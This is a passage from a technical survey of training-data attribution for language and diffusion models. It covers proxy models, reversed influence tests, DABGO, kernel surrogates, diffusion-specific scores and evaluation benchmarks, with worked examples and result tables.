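Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude that a similar architecture matters more than a similar size. The image results support this, but choosing a proxy from the same general family may not be enough. ResNet-18 is nominally related to ResNet-9 but did worse than a simple convolutional network, which scored 0.14. Adding three layers to the Music Transformer cut its score by over a third. All the text proxies were versions of GPT-2, so the experiment provides no evidence about proxies for a language model with a different design.

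An outsider who can query the target can also train the proxy to imitate the target's output probabilities (distillation). This brought the proxies' outputs closer to the target's but hardly changed the LDS, which rose from 0.324 to 0.332 for the same-architecture ResNet-9 and fell from 0.169 to 0.167 for GPT-2. Two models can give similar outputs with different parameters, and attribution depends on gradients with respect to those parameters.

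Scores from the pretrained GPT-2 had an LDS of 0.18, slightly above the 0.16 from a copy fine-tuned on the Wikipedia text. An outsider could therefore sometimes skip training the proxy, but this also suggests that the scores contain little information about what the fine-tuning run did.

All these experiments assume that the outsider has the full training set, which is often the hardest thing to get. Zhang, Deng and colleagues point to laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, but nobody can compute a document's gradient from a summary. With the data and a good guess at the architecture, an outsider could estimate which kinds of document usually matter to models trained in this way. That might support a claim about a publisher's whole catalogue, but it would not establish that one article caused one answer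 from a particular chatbot. A good LDS would not establish this either, because it concerns newly trained models of the same kind.

### Training on the output and watching the training data

Computing influence scores on a proxy still requires a gradient for every training example. A reversed test needs gradients only for the output, because it measures how training on the output would change the loss on each training example. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, propose that this change is strongly correlated with how removing the example from training would change the loss on the output.

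For influence functions, they are equal. Let q be the gradient of the output's loss and g the gradient of a training example's loss. Then

rise in the output's loss if we remove the example = (1/N) × q · H⁻¹g

fall in the example's loss if we add the output = (1/N) × g · H⁻¹q

The Hessian is symmetric because the order of the two derivatives in each entry doesn't matter. Its inverse is therefore symmetric too, so the right-hand sides are equal.

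With real changes, the equality is only approximate. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 again, with their mean as the model, half the squared difference as the loss, and 5 as the output:

| Training number | Rise in the loss on 5 if we remove the number | Fall in the number's loss if we add 5 | Influence formula for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.62 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −0.44 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
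| 3 | −0.28 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 1.18 | 1.50 |

The numbers are in the same order in all three columns, but removing the 10 has over three times the effect that the reversed test measures.

Ko and colleagues compared the two directions by retraining models. For logistic regression on single images, the Pearson correlations were 0.97 to 1.00 across three datasets, and the rank correlations were 0.73 to 0.90. For a convolutional network, the effects of single images were too noisy to compare, so they used 30 groups of images in which 0% to 100% of the labels were wrong. The rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.99, but the groups made the test easy. A group full of wrong labels is harmful in one direction and conflicts with clean test images in the other, so both measurements may just follow the share of wrong labels.

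One trains the finished model for a few steps on the output, then compares each training example's loss before and after. Computing a loss takes only a forward pass through the model. On an image model, Ko and colleagues found that computing a gradient took up to 11 times as long as a forward pass and five times as much memory. Training the model to forget the output also works, and the losses of related examples should then rise.

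The reversed test needs only about 4 gigabytes to store one loss for each of a billion examples, compared with 131 terabytes for the compressed gradients described earlier. But stored gradients can be reused for every later query, while the reversed test has to run the whole corpus through a newly altered model each time. A forward pass is usually estimated to take a third of the computation of a training step, so three queries would take about as much computation as one pass of pretraining, or as computing all the gradients once.

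Like the tail-patch test, brief training with plain gradient steps omits the curvature correction. It therefore amounts to the plain gradient product, which did poorly in many of the earlier tests. A better version has to rescale the steps to correct for curvature.

### DABGO

Berdoz and colleagues adapted the reversed test to open-ended text in a method called DABGO. They train two copies of the finished model for ten steps each, one to learn a generated text and the other to forget it. At each step they divide every parameter's gradient by an estimate of its curvature. A training passage's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

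Earlier methods, including some for generated images, used forgetting alone. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that learning and forgetting capture complementary signals. Using both may also help simply because the effects of curvature cancel when the two are averaged. In the example above, adding the 5 moves the mean from 4 to 4.2, and the loss on the 10 falls by 1.18. Moving the mean the other way, to 3.8, raises the loss by 1.22. The two changes average 1.20 in size, which is exactly the gradient of 6 times the step of 0.2. With ten steps in a real network, the cancellation is only partial because the two paths are not exact mirror images.

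The tests used the Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg models described earlier, two GPT-2-style models trained on 230 million and 2 million tokens respectively. The main measure was again the percentage change in a text's probability, a version of the tail-patch test that counts rises and falls alike. For the top three passages on Wikipedia, learning alone gave a change of 23%, forgetting alone 83%, and both together 101%. The next table gives the change for the top ten passages.

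| How the passages are chosen | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 9% | 50% |
| BM25 | 57% | 103% |
| TrackStar | 9% | 56% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 30% | 216% |
| DABGO | 78% | 355% |

The comparison favours DABGO somewhat, because both its scores and this measure ignore the direction of the change. A high-scoring passage may have made the model either more or less likely to write the text. Crediting sources requires distinguishing these cases, so the scores would need to keep the sign of the change.

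Berdoz and colleagues also used retraining to check the rankings for four texts generated by the Gutenberg model. They removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages, between 0.1% and 0.6% of the training set, and trained a new model on the rest. The average loss on the four texts was consistently higher when they removed DABGO's passages than when they removed those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko.

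This is the right kind of test, but it uses only four texts. If all four methods were equally good, DABGO would still have the highest average a quarter of the time. The three removal sizes aren't independent checks, since the top 100 passages include the top 20. Berdoz and colleagues also don't describe repeating the runs with other seeds, which would show how much the averages vary by chance.

The overlap between passages complicates the result further. Each passage has 256 tokens and starts 128 tokens after the one before, so removing a single passage leaves all its text in its two neighbours. A method that happens to select runs of neighbouring passages could therefore do better than one that selects equally influential passages from different places.

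I take the check as a sign that DABGO finds groups of passages that influence a very small model whose prose is barely coherent. It doesn't establish that any single passage's score is accurate, or that the method would work on a model with billions of parameters. Berdoz and colleagues call DABGO impractical for industrial models because each query takes two full passes over the corpus.

### Tasks that interact

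DABGO scores each passage separately, so it can't detect that two passages matter only in combination. Additive surrogates have the same limitation. Suppose that training on either of two tasks alone improves a result from 0 to 1, but training on both leaves it at 0 because the tasks interfere with each other. The best additive surrogate gives each task a score of 0 and predicts a result of 0.5 whether the model is trained on neither task, one or both.

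Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, replace the sum of scores with a kernel surrogate. It predicts the result for a new combination of tasks from the combinations already measured:

predicted result = sum over measured combinations of c × e^(−γd)

Here d is the number of tasks in one combination but not the other, γ sets how quickly a measured combination's weight falls as d grows, and each measured combination has its own coefficient c. In the example, if e^(−γ) is 0.5, the coefficients −1.78, 2.22, 2.22 and −1.78 reproduce all four results. With more tasks, the surrogate has to predict results for combinations nobody has measured, and a penalty on large coefficients keeps it from fitting noise.

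Zhang, Duan and Zhang replace the training run for each combination with a small regression that takes seconds to fit. They use a linear approximation of the model and projected gradients, as TRAK does. The linear approximation's average error ranged from 0.4% to 2.4% across their four settings.

| Setting | LDS of additive surrogate | LDS of kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
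| A quadratic formula modulo 97 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment examples in a prompt | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin-flip puzzles in a prompt | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Ten robot tasks | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The improvements are modest, and the one for addition is uncertain because the kernel surrogate's score varied by about 0.12 between runs. The two prompt settings concern examples that the model reads when it answers, not training data. To rank single items, Zhang, Duan and Zhang take each item and average the predicted results over many combinations that include it, which again reduces the item's interactions to one number.

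The largest test used 500 prompt examples, and the approach would not extend to a billion documents. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, while a billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷. The kernel surrogate doesn't estimate each pair separately, but it relies on some measured combinations being more similar to the new one than others. Two random halves of ten tasks differ in about five tasks, give or take 1.6, so similarity varies considerably. Two random halves of a billion documents differ in 500 million documents, give or take about 16,000. Every measured combination is then almost equally far from the new one, so the surrogate has almost no way to distinguish them.

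A developer could still group the corpus into a few dozen sources, such as code, encyclopaedias and forums, and train small proxy models on different combinations of them. A kernel surrogate fitted to the results might then show whether code and mathematics help more together than separately, though it could not identify which documents were responsible.

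## How does attribution work for diffusion models?

Most of the calculations described so far need only a training loss and its gradient, so they also apply to diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. Choosing what to measure is harder because a diffusion model has no quick way to compute the probability of an image, whereas a language model can compute the probability of any text in one pass. Researchers measure other quantities instead, and those with the best theoretical support have often been worse at predicting the effects of retraining.

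### Adding noise and taking it away

To train a diffusion model, a program picks an image, a noise level (usually from 1 to 1,000) and a random noise value for every pixel. It then mixes the image and the noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest, where almost none of the image remains. The model receives the noisy image and the noise level. If it generates images from text, it also receives a caption. It predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual noise.

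For example, at a noise level where a is 0.64, a pixel with a value of 0.8 and noise of −0.5 becomes 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. A model that predicts noise of −0.4 has a loss of 0.01. Its prediction implies that the clean pixel was (0.34 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.8 = 0.725, slightly below the true value.

Generation starts from pure noise at the highest level. The program removes part of the noise that the model predicts, which leaves a slightly cleaner image at a lower level, and repeats this until no noise is left. Faster procedures skip most of the levels and finish in about 50 steps.

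The loss on one image is an average over noise levels and random noise, so estimating it takes many passes through the model. With 100 noise levels per image, scoring 5,000 training images requires computing 500,000 gradients.

### Stand-ins for the likelihood

The natural measurement would be the log-probability of the finished image, as it is for a text. But a diffusion model only defines probabilities for single steps, and the image's probability is the total over every chain of noisy images that could end in it. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, note that an exact calculation exists. But it gives the model's own probability only if generation adds no fresh noise, and its gradient is difficult to compute.

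They consider three substitutes for the image's log-probability: the training loss on the image; the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which the log-probability can't fall below; and the probability of the particular chain of noisy images that produced the image, if that chain was saved.

The loss and the ELBO add up the same errors with different weights. The loss counts every noise level equally, while the ELBO, with a common choice of settings, gives the lowest level about 50 times the weight of the highest. The ELBO is easier to justify as a proxy for the likelihood because it is a lower bound on it.

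One can also compare images directly. Unlike text generators, two diffusion models trained separately on the same data tend to produce nearly the same image from the same starting noise. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, therefore generate an image from the same noise and caption before and after removing training data, and measure how much the two images differ. This comparison is closest to what an artist would want to know, but it requires a retrained model, so it is used to check influence scores rather than compute them.

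### Why leaving out the actual noise helps

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, began with TRAK, which compares compressed gradients after correcting for what the training gradients have in common. They first used the gradient of the denoising loss, because they wanted to predict changes in that loss. They then tried the gradient of the squared length of the predicted noise, without comparing it to the actual noise. There is no theoretical reason to expect this to work, since nobody trains a model to make its predicted noise short.

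The version with the squared length, which became D-TRAK, worked much better. In one set of tests on two classes of CIFAR-10 images, it raised the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for generated images from 0.12 to 0.23. Even the plain average of the predicted noise values reached 0.21, while the ELBO reached only 0.04.

The two gradients are easy to compare. Let J be the matrix that records how each predicted noise value changes with each parameter. Then, averaged over noise levels and noise,

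gradient of the loss = 2 × (predicted noise − actual noise) · J

gradient of the squared length = 2 × (predicted noise) · J

Zheng and colleagues also tried mixtures of the predicted and the actual noise with different weights. The ordinary loss, which weights the two equally, did worst, and scores improved as the mixture moved towards either one alone.

Zheng and colleagues tentatively suggest that the alternatives retain more of the information in J. A trained model predicts most of the noise correctly, so the difference in the first formula is a small error. Suppose the actual noise is 1 in two draws, the model predicts 0.9 and then 1.1, and J is 1 both times. The loss gradients are −0.2 and +0.2, which cancel, while the other gradients are 1.8 and 2.2. Log-odds helped with language models for a similar reason, because they remove a factor that shrinks as the model becomes confident. Zheng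 and colleagues also found that TRAK worked best on a checkpoint from before training ended, while D-TRAK worked best on the final model. This fits their explanation, because the errors are larger earlier in training, but doesn't prove it.

The curvature correction may account for another part of the improvement. TRAK and D-TRAK estimate curvature from products of the same gradients that they compare, so replacing the loss also changes the curvature matrix. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead use the Gauss–Newton matrix. For a squared distance, the second derivative with respect to each prediction is always 2, which gives

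G = average of 2 × JᵀJ

The actual noise has dropped out. The paper approximates G with K-FAC, which replaces each layer's matrix with two small ones, and shows how to apply it to the types of layer in diffusion models. With this approximation, the ordinary loss gradient predicted changes in the loss better than TRAK or D-TRAK did in every setting tested. Much of D-TRAK's advantage may therefore have come from avoiding a poor curvature estimate.

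TRAK and D-TRAK were also more sensitive than K-FAC to the damping term, and often failed completely when it was too small. Finding a good value requires retrained models to test against, which an ordinary user doesn't have. With K-FAC, almost any sufficiently small value worked reasonably well.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, surprisingly, the gradient of the loss predicted changes in the ELBO and the log-probability better than the gradient of the ELBO did. They traced this to the ordinary loss giving high noise levels more weight than the ELBO does. Scores computed at a high noise level predicted changes in the loss at lower levels well, sometimes better than scores computed at those lower levels. It is still unclear why scores from high noise levels can be better predictors.

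The scores were also consistently biased. They predicted that removing some groups of images would lower the loss on a generated image and removing others would raise it, but in practice removal mostly raised it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find important images but do not predict the size of the change in loss accurately enough for questions such as copyright infringement.

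### Comparing two models' predictions

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue against measuring the loss at all in *Diffusion Attribution Score*. The loss compares each model's prediction with the actual noise, so two models can make different predictions and have the same loss. If the noise is 1 and the models predict 1.1 and 0.9, both have a loss of 0.01, and the change in loss is zero. The squared length of the prediction does differ, at 1.21 and 0.81. But it reduces a whole image of noise to one number, so it is the same for two-pixel predictions of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

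One proposed method measures the squared distance between the predictions of two models, one trained with a given example and one without it, averaged over noise levels. To avoid retraining, the method assumes that predictions change linearly with the parameters, and estimates the change in the parameters with the leave-one-out formula for regression that TRAK also uses.

A small experiment supports the objection. Lin and colleagues generated 60 images, retrained the model without 1,000 random training images, and generated the 60 images again from the same starting noise. The amount each image changed had a correlation of 0.26 with the change in loss and 0.49 with the change in predicted noise. Sixty pairs are too few to be confident about the difference between these correlations, and neither is strong.

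The table gives the LDS for generated images, using 100 noise levels. The first column of scores is for a simple baseline that ranks training images by their similarity to the generated image, as measured by CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

| Training images | CLIP similarity | TRAK | D-TRAK | Diffusion Attribution Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 (5,000) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
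| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| ArtBench-2 (5,000 paintings) | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| ArtBench-5 (12,500 paintings) | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

TRAK, D-TRAK and the Diffusion Attribution Score all predicted changes less accurately for generated images, which are the ones people care about, than for real images held out of training. On CIFAR-2, the Diffusion Attribution Score reached 0.43 for the real images.

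Because the new score squares the change, it can't be negative, so an image that made the output less likely can score as highly as one that made it more likely. This is odd for a score meant to assign credit. Adding the scores of several images also doesn't give the squared change from removing them together. If removing either of two images shifts a prediction by 0.1 in the same direction, removing both shifts it by 0.2, and the squared change is 0.04, twice the sum of the two scores. If the two shifts are in opposite directions, the squared change from removing both is 0.

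Even so, the summed scores predicted changes in the loss better than D-TRAK did. This may be partly because of the bias that Mlodozeniec and colleagues observed. If removing images nearly always raises the loss, leaving the sign out of a score discards little information.

### Forgetting the generated image

Wang and colleagues make a trained model unlearn the generated image, then look for the training images it has unlearned as well, which avoids comparing gradients. The method relies on a training image's effect on the output being nearly the same as the output's effect on that image.

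The forgetting step moves the parameters so that the loss on the generated image rises:

new parameters = old parameters + (step size ÷ N) × F⁻¹ × gradient of the loss on the generated image

Here N is the number of training images and F is a rough curvature estimate, with one number per parameter. Dividing by F limits changes to parameters that matter to the training data, which protects the rest of what the model has learned. One step can be enough. Wang and colleagues change only the parameters that connect words in the caption to regions of the image, which worked better than changing all the parameters. A training image's score is its loss after forgetting minus its loss before.

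The test took an unusual amount of computation, with 330 training runs per method. The original model had been trained from scratch on MSCOCO, a set of 118,287 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated images, Wang and colleagues trained three new models, leaving out the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 photographs that a method ranked highest. The table gives the average rise in the loss on the generated image, in thousandths, and the average squared change in its pixels, in hundredths.

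| How the photographs are chosen | Rise in loss, 500 removed | Rise in loss, 4,000 removed | Change in pixels, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| DINO (image similarity) | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Forgetting | 5.6 | 9.8 | 6.1 |

Removing 4,000 random photographs had no more effect than removing 500, so the 3.5 must come almost entirely from retraining. Beyond that 3.5, removing the 500 photographs chosen by forgetting raised the loss by about 2.1, and removing those chosen by DINO, a general-purpose image network, raised it by about 1.3. Forgetting's lead over D-TRAK is within the margin of error, and removing D-TRAK's photographs changed the actual picture more. D-TRAK's formula was chosen because it gave a high LDS on small models, so its success in this different test is good evidence that the improvement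 is real.

Without the curvature correction, forgetting did no better than chance at identifying photographs. Replacing the loss with D-TRAK's squared length didn't improve forgetting the way it improved TRAK, which again suggests that D-TRAK's formula corrects a weakness in how TRAK compares gradients.

### Parts of a picture and stages of generation

Different training images can influence the subject and the background of a generated picture. Wang and colleagues can attribute part of a picture by making the model forget only what is inside a chosen rectangle. In a generated scene with a motorcycle and a stop sign, they made the model forget each object separately, and the method identified different training images for each. This example doesn't show that removing the images identified for one object would spoil that object and leave the other intact.

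Generation also has stages, and different training images could matter at each. Journey TRAK, an earlier adaptation of TRAK, attributes a noisy image from partway through generation instead of the finished picture. A ranking for one stage evidently works poorly as a ranking for the whole image. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Journey TRAK's scores predicted changes in the loss on finished images less well than TRAK's, with an LDS of 0.12 against 0.16 on CIFAR-2. They expected this, because Journey TRAK is designed to attribute a stage of generation rather than the finished image. On MSCOCO, where the scores came from a single noise level, removing the top 4,000 photographs raised the loss by 0.0057, compared with 0.0071 for TRAK.

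### Images with a known cause

Retraining a large image model from scratch is infeasible, so most of the same team had earlier built a benchmark that avoids it. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a publicly released text-to-image model, on a chosen example, which was either one photograph of an object or a handful of pictures in one style. Fine-tuning tied the example to a new word, and prompts containing that word then produced images of, say, the same cat in a watercolour. Each fine-tuning run took six minutes, and the researchers made over 18,000 models and more than 4 million images.

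An attribution method passes the test if it ranks the chosen example above other images from the original training set. The researchers know the correct answer because they added the example themselves, and the model could not have learned what the new word meant without it.

The MSCOCO test instead counts a set of photographs as influential if a model trained without them represents the output worse. Wang and colleagues' benchmark establishes one definite cause, but it doesn't measure the influence of the millions of other images from which the model learned what cats and watercolours look like, and it counts all of them as wrong answers. They acknowledge this, calling their ground truth noisy but informative. The chosen example also has an unfair advantage over an ordinary training image because the model trained on it last, with little else.

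Results on the benchmark carried over only weakly to MSCOCO. Wang and colleagues had used the benchmark to train image-similarity networks for attribution. On MSCOCO, the trained version of CLIP did slightly better than the original, but the trained version of DINO did no better.

Forgetting, which had no such training, did well on both. In the 2024 study, Wang and colleagues tested it on 400 images from 20 of the fine-tuned models, with the true examples mixed in among 100,000 other images. It matched the trained networks on objects and clearly beat them on artistic styles. The networks sometimes confused an image's style with its subject. D-TRAK did worse than forgetting here, so its approximations may be less accurate in a larger model.

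### From hours to milliseconds

The forgetting method has to run every training image through the altered model at many noise levels, which on MSCOCO takes over two hours per generated image on one A100 GPU. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* that image services charge about 5 to 10 cents per image, so attribution at this speed would cost far more than the service charges.

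They trained an embedding model to imitate the slow scores, as follows.

1. Improve the slow method by replacing its rough curvature estimate with EK-FAC.
2. Generate 5,000 images and find the 10,000 training photographs that look most like each one.
3. Score and rank those photographs with the slow method, which gives 50 million ranked pairs.
4. Combine two existing embeddings, DINO for the image and CLIP for the caption, and train a small network on top of them so that similarity between embeddings predicts the rank.

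A tenth of the photographs used to train the network came from outside the 10,000 neighbours and were treated as irrelevant. Without them, the network learned fine distinctions between similar photographs but was worse at recognising unrelated ones.

The table gives the results of the same retraining test, again with the rise in loss in thousandths.

| Method | Time per query | Storage | Rise in loss, 500 removed | Rise in loss, 4,000 removed |
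|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings before training | 18.6 ms | 578 MB | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| Embeddings after training | 18.7 ms | 354 MB | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 30 GB | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Forgetting with EK-FAC | 2.28 hours | 1.9 GB | 5.8 | 10.7 |

Random removal alone causes an effect of 3.5. When this is subtracted, the fast method with trained embeddings achieves 76% to 81% of the slow method's effect and is over 400,000 times faster. With untrained embeddings it achieves about 60%, so most of what it finds is ordinary visual and verbal similarity. Generating the image took 21.5 seconds, so attribution adds almost nothing to the wait.

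The preparation takes about 960 hours on one A100 to score 10,000 photographs for each of 5,000 images, assuming the slow method's running time is proportional to the number of photographs. A developer would have to repeat this for each new model. Wang and colleagues also note that the embeddings capture only the order of the scores. The embeddings therefore don't show whether one photograph dominated or a thousand contributed equally, which is information a payment scheme would need.

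Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, changed both the slow method and the fast one. Their target is close to that of the Diffusion Attribution Score. They compare the scores of the original and retrained models. Here, a score is the direction in which a noisy image would have to change to become more probable. Most kinds of diffusion model compute this direction in some form, including flow-matching models, which learn a smooth path from noise to image. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on a particular training loss.

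The slow version, TID, estimates the change with K-FAC instead of random projection. It uses the same noise levels and the same random noise for the generated image and every training image, so differences in the noise don't affect the comparison. It also normalises each layer's gradients, because gradients at high noise levels would otherwise dominate the result. Like the Diffusion Attribution Score, it squares the change, which discards its sign.

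The fast version, TIDE, uses the activations that the diffusion model produces in a single forward pass, so it needs no separate image network. It compresses these activations to as few as 768 numbers. TIDE is trained to reproduce TID's rankings, which are computed for each batch during training rather than prepared in advance as a fixed set of scores. Liu and colleagues report that, in retraining tests on CIFAR-10, ArtBench-10 and MSCOCO, TID beat the best forgetting-based methods on two of the three datasets. TIDE kept most of TID's accuracy with four to five orders of magnitude less computation per query.

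### How far this reaches towards commercial image models

The models in the retraining tests were small or lightly fine-tuned. The CIFAR models had 36 million parameters, and a model of celebrity faces had 119 million. The ArtBench tests used Stable Diffusion, but the researchers trained only 25.5 million added parameters on a few thousand paintings. The scores cover only those paintings, not the images used to pretrain Stable Diffusion. The MSCOCO model was trained from scratch, but its training set is over 3,000 times smaller than LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web.

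Wang and colleagues applied their fast embeddings to Stable Diffusion and LAION-400M. Because retraining was impossible, they checked only whether the embeddings reproduced the slow method's rankings, and only among the 100,000 images nearest to each query. This check doesn't test whether the slow method itself ranks images correctly at this scale. One reason for doubt is that on Stable Diffusion, unlike on MSCOCO, the slow method's rankings followed the similarity of the captions more than the similarity of the pictures. Running the slow method on all of LAION-400M would take about 320 days per query on one A100, even if Stable Diffusion needed no more time per image than the MSCOCO model.

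When the training set is large, there may also be less influence to attribute. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, once the training set was big enough, the probability of a generated image hardly depended on which half of the data the model had trained on. They cite a related finding that models trained on two large sets with no images in common produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. If that holds for commercial models, most individual training images have almost no effect on a typical output, and a ranking of them would mostly reflect random error.

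Removing all of an artist's pictures from the training data could still change what a model generates. Each random half of the data contains about half of those pictures, so swapping one half for another doesn't remove the artist's style. Testing this would require training a model without any of the artist's pictures, which none of these studies did for a model trained on hundreds of millions of images.

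## Are the highest-scoring examples the ones the output depended on?

Someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer will usually read the ten or twenty training examples with the highest influence scores. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is a poor test of whether that short list is right, because it evaluates predictions on random subsets of the data, where the results mostly reflect the combined effect of thousands of unremarkable examples.

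Suppose a measurement depends on 10,010 training examples whose effects simply add up. Ten of them raise it by 10 each, and the other 10,000 change it by 1 each, half raising it and half lowering it. Removing the ten lowers the measurement by 100. But when the measurement is compared across random halves of the data, each example adds to its variance in proportion to the square of the example's effect, so the ten contribute 10 × 10² = 1,000 parts of the variance and the others contribute 10,000 × 1² = 10,000.

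- A method that scores the ordinary examples perfectly and gives the ten important ones a score of zero has a correlation of √(10,000 ÷ 11,000) = 0.95 with the true results.
- A method that scores the ten perfectly and gives everything else a score of zero has a correlation of √(1,000 ÷ 11,000) = 0.30.

The first method scores nearly perfectly on this measure even though its top ten would contain none of the examples that mattered most. Smaller removals don't help, because a subset that leaves out a random 1% of the data has a 90% chance of keeping all ten, and only about one subset in 230 loses two or more.

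The LDS also ignores the size of the predictions, so it didn't penalise TRAK and EK-FAC for being wrong by orders of magnitude in the MAGIC experiments.

### Four methods on one fine-tuning task

Despite these limits, the LDS is useful for comparing methods on the same task. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, scored the training data for 50 test passages, and checked the scores against 400 retrained models. The table gives the average correlations between predicted and actual results.

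| Method | Spearman (LDS) | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Squaring the Pearson correlation roughly estimates how much of the variation between retrained models each method accounts for. The share is about 96% for MAGIC, 19% for SOURCE, 9% for EK-FAC and 4% for TrackStar. MAGIC's result shows that the differences between the retrained models were almost entirely predictable from the data, so noise can't be the reason for the other methods' low scores.

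TrackStar was at a disadvantage because it compressed each module's gradient to 1,024 numbers, while EK-FAC used full gradients. The queries were also existing Wikipedia passages rather than text the model had generated.

An LDS of 0.26 could come from a method that finds the most important examples but scores the rest poorly, or from one that is mediocre throughout. Researchers have to examine the highest-ranked examples to tell which.

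### Attribution compared with simpler tools

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) criticises the LDS for different reasons. The LDS requires hundreds of retrained models, which is infeasible at larger scales, and it doesn't measure whether the scores are useful for a particular task. The *DATE-LM* benchmark instead tests attribution methods on three tasks, and includes simpler tools that could do the same tasks.

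The first job is choosing training data. Jiao and colleagues continued the pretraining of a billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples chosen by each method, then gave it seven standard tests, such as science questions and sentence endings. From the earlier of two starting points, average accuracy was 46.7% with random data, 47.5% with BM25, 47.6% with cosine similarity between gradients, and 47.7% with a small classifier that rates how educational a text is. These differences are tiny, and the gradient method took 11 times the computation of random selection. When they chose data for fine-tuning, the two gradient methods did no better than random selection on any of three tests.

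The second task is to find the unsafe examples, of which there are fewer than 100, among 10,000 harmless conversations. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for Llama-3.2-1B. Random ranking would score about 0.01. The harder version of the test includes refusals of harmful requests in the harmless data.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (a safety classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
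| Similarity of model activations | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Attribution methods often failed to distinguish refusals from the unsafe answers they were meant to prevent. A classifier can distinguish them using the text of the answer, so it is better at finding unsafe text. But the benchmark counts every refusal as a mistake, even though a refusal may well have influenced how the model handles harmful requests. Retraining without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest did make the model safer.

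The third job is tracing a fact to the training texts that support it. In earlier benchmarks, these texts shared many words with the query, so text search could find them easily. Jiao and colleagues replaced some of the names in the texts, for example Microsoft with Google, to reduce this overlap. The next table gives the share of supporting texts that each method placed in its top 50.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
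|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.5% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| Similarity of model activations | 37.6% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Inner product of gradients | 46.6% | 46.5% | 22.6% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 49.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| LESS | 50.0% | 57.3% | 49.1% |
| EK-FAC | 46.5% | 48.5% | not run |

Jiao and colleagues' results on this task are more mixed than their conclusion that attribution consistently beats the simpler tools. On the largest model, comparing activations did as well as the best gradient method, and plain inner products did worse than BM25. In a further test, retraining the model without the texts that attribution methods had identified did change its factual predictions.

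DATE-LM's queries for the fact task are short factual statements, and its data-selection tests mostly have fixed answer options. None of its three tasks tests whether a method can trace a long answer back to training data.

### Training with and without a grammatical pattern

A benchmark for attribution methods must identify the training examples that an output depended on. Sindlinger and colleagues did this by training each model twice, once on a full corpus and once without the sentences containing a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model trained on the full corpus handles a query correctly, the removed sentences are probably the reason, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

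The researchers used GPT-2-style models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For four grammatical patterns, they tested the models on fixed pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. They then scored a sample of five million training sentences and ranked them by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one.

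The table covers the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Precision is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contain the pattern, averaged over the pairs that only the fully trained model got right. GradSim is the cosine similarity of compressed gradients.

| Correct sentence | Accuracy with the pattern | Accuracy without it | Precision, GradSim | Precision, TrackStar | Precision, K-FAC |
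|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars. | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| I'm not playing anymore. | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Which girls ran? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| The boy hurt himself. | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best of the attribution methods on every pattern, but seven of its top ten sentences for "himself" did not contain the pattern. BM25 found that pattern perfectly, because the pattern was defined by the pronouns themselves and the two test sentences differ only in a pronoun. BM25 matched K-FAC on questions like "Which girls ran?" and did worse on the other two patterns.

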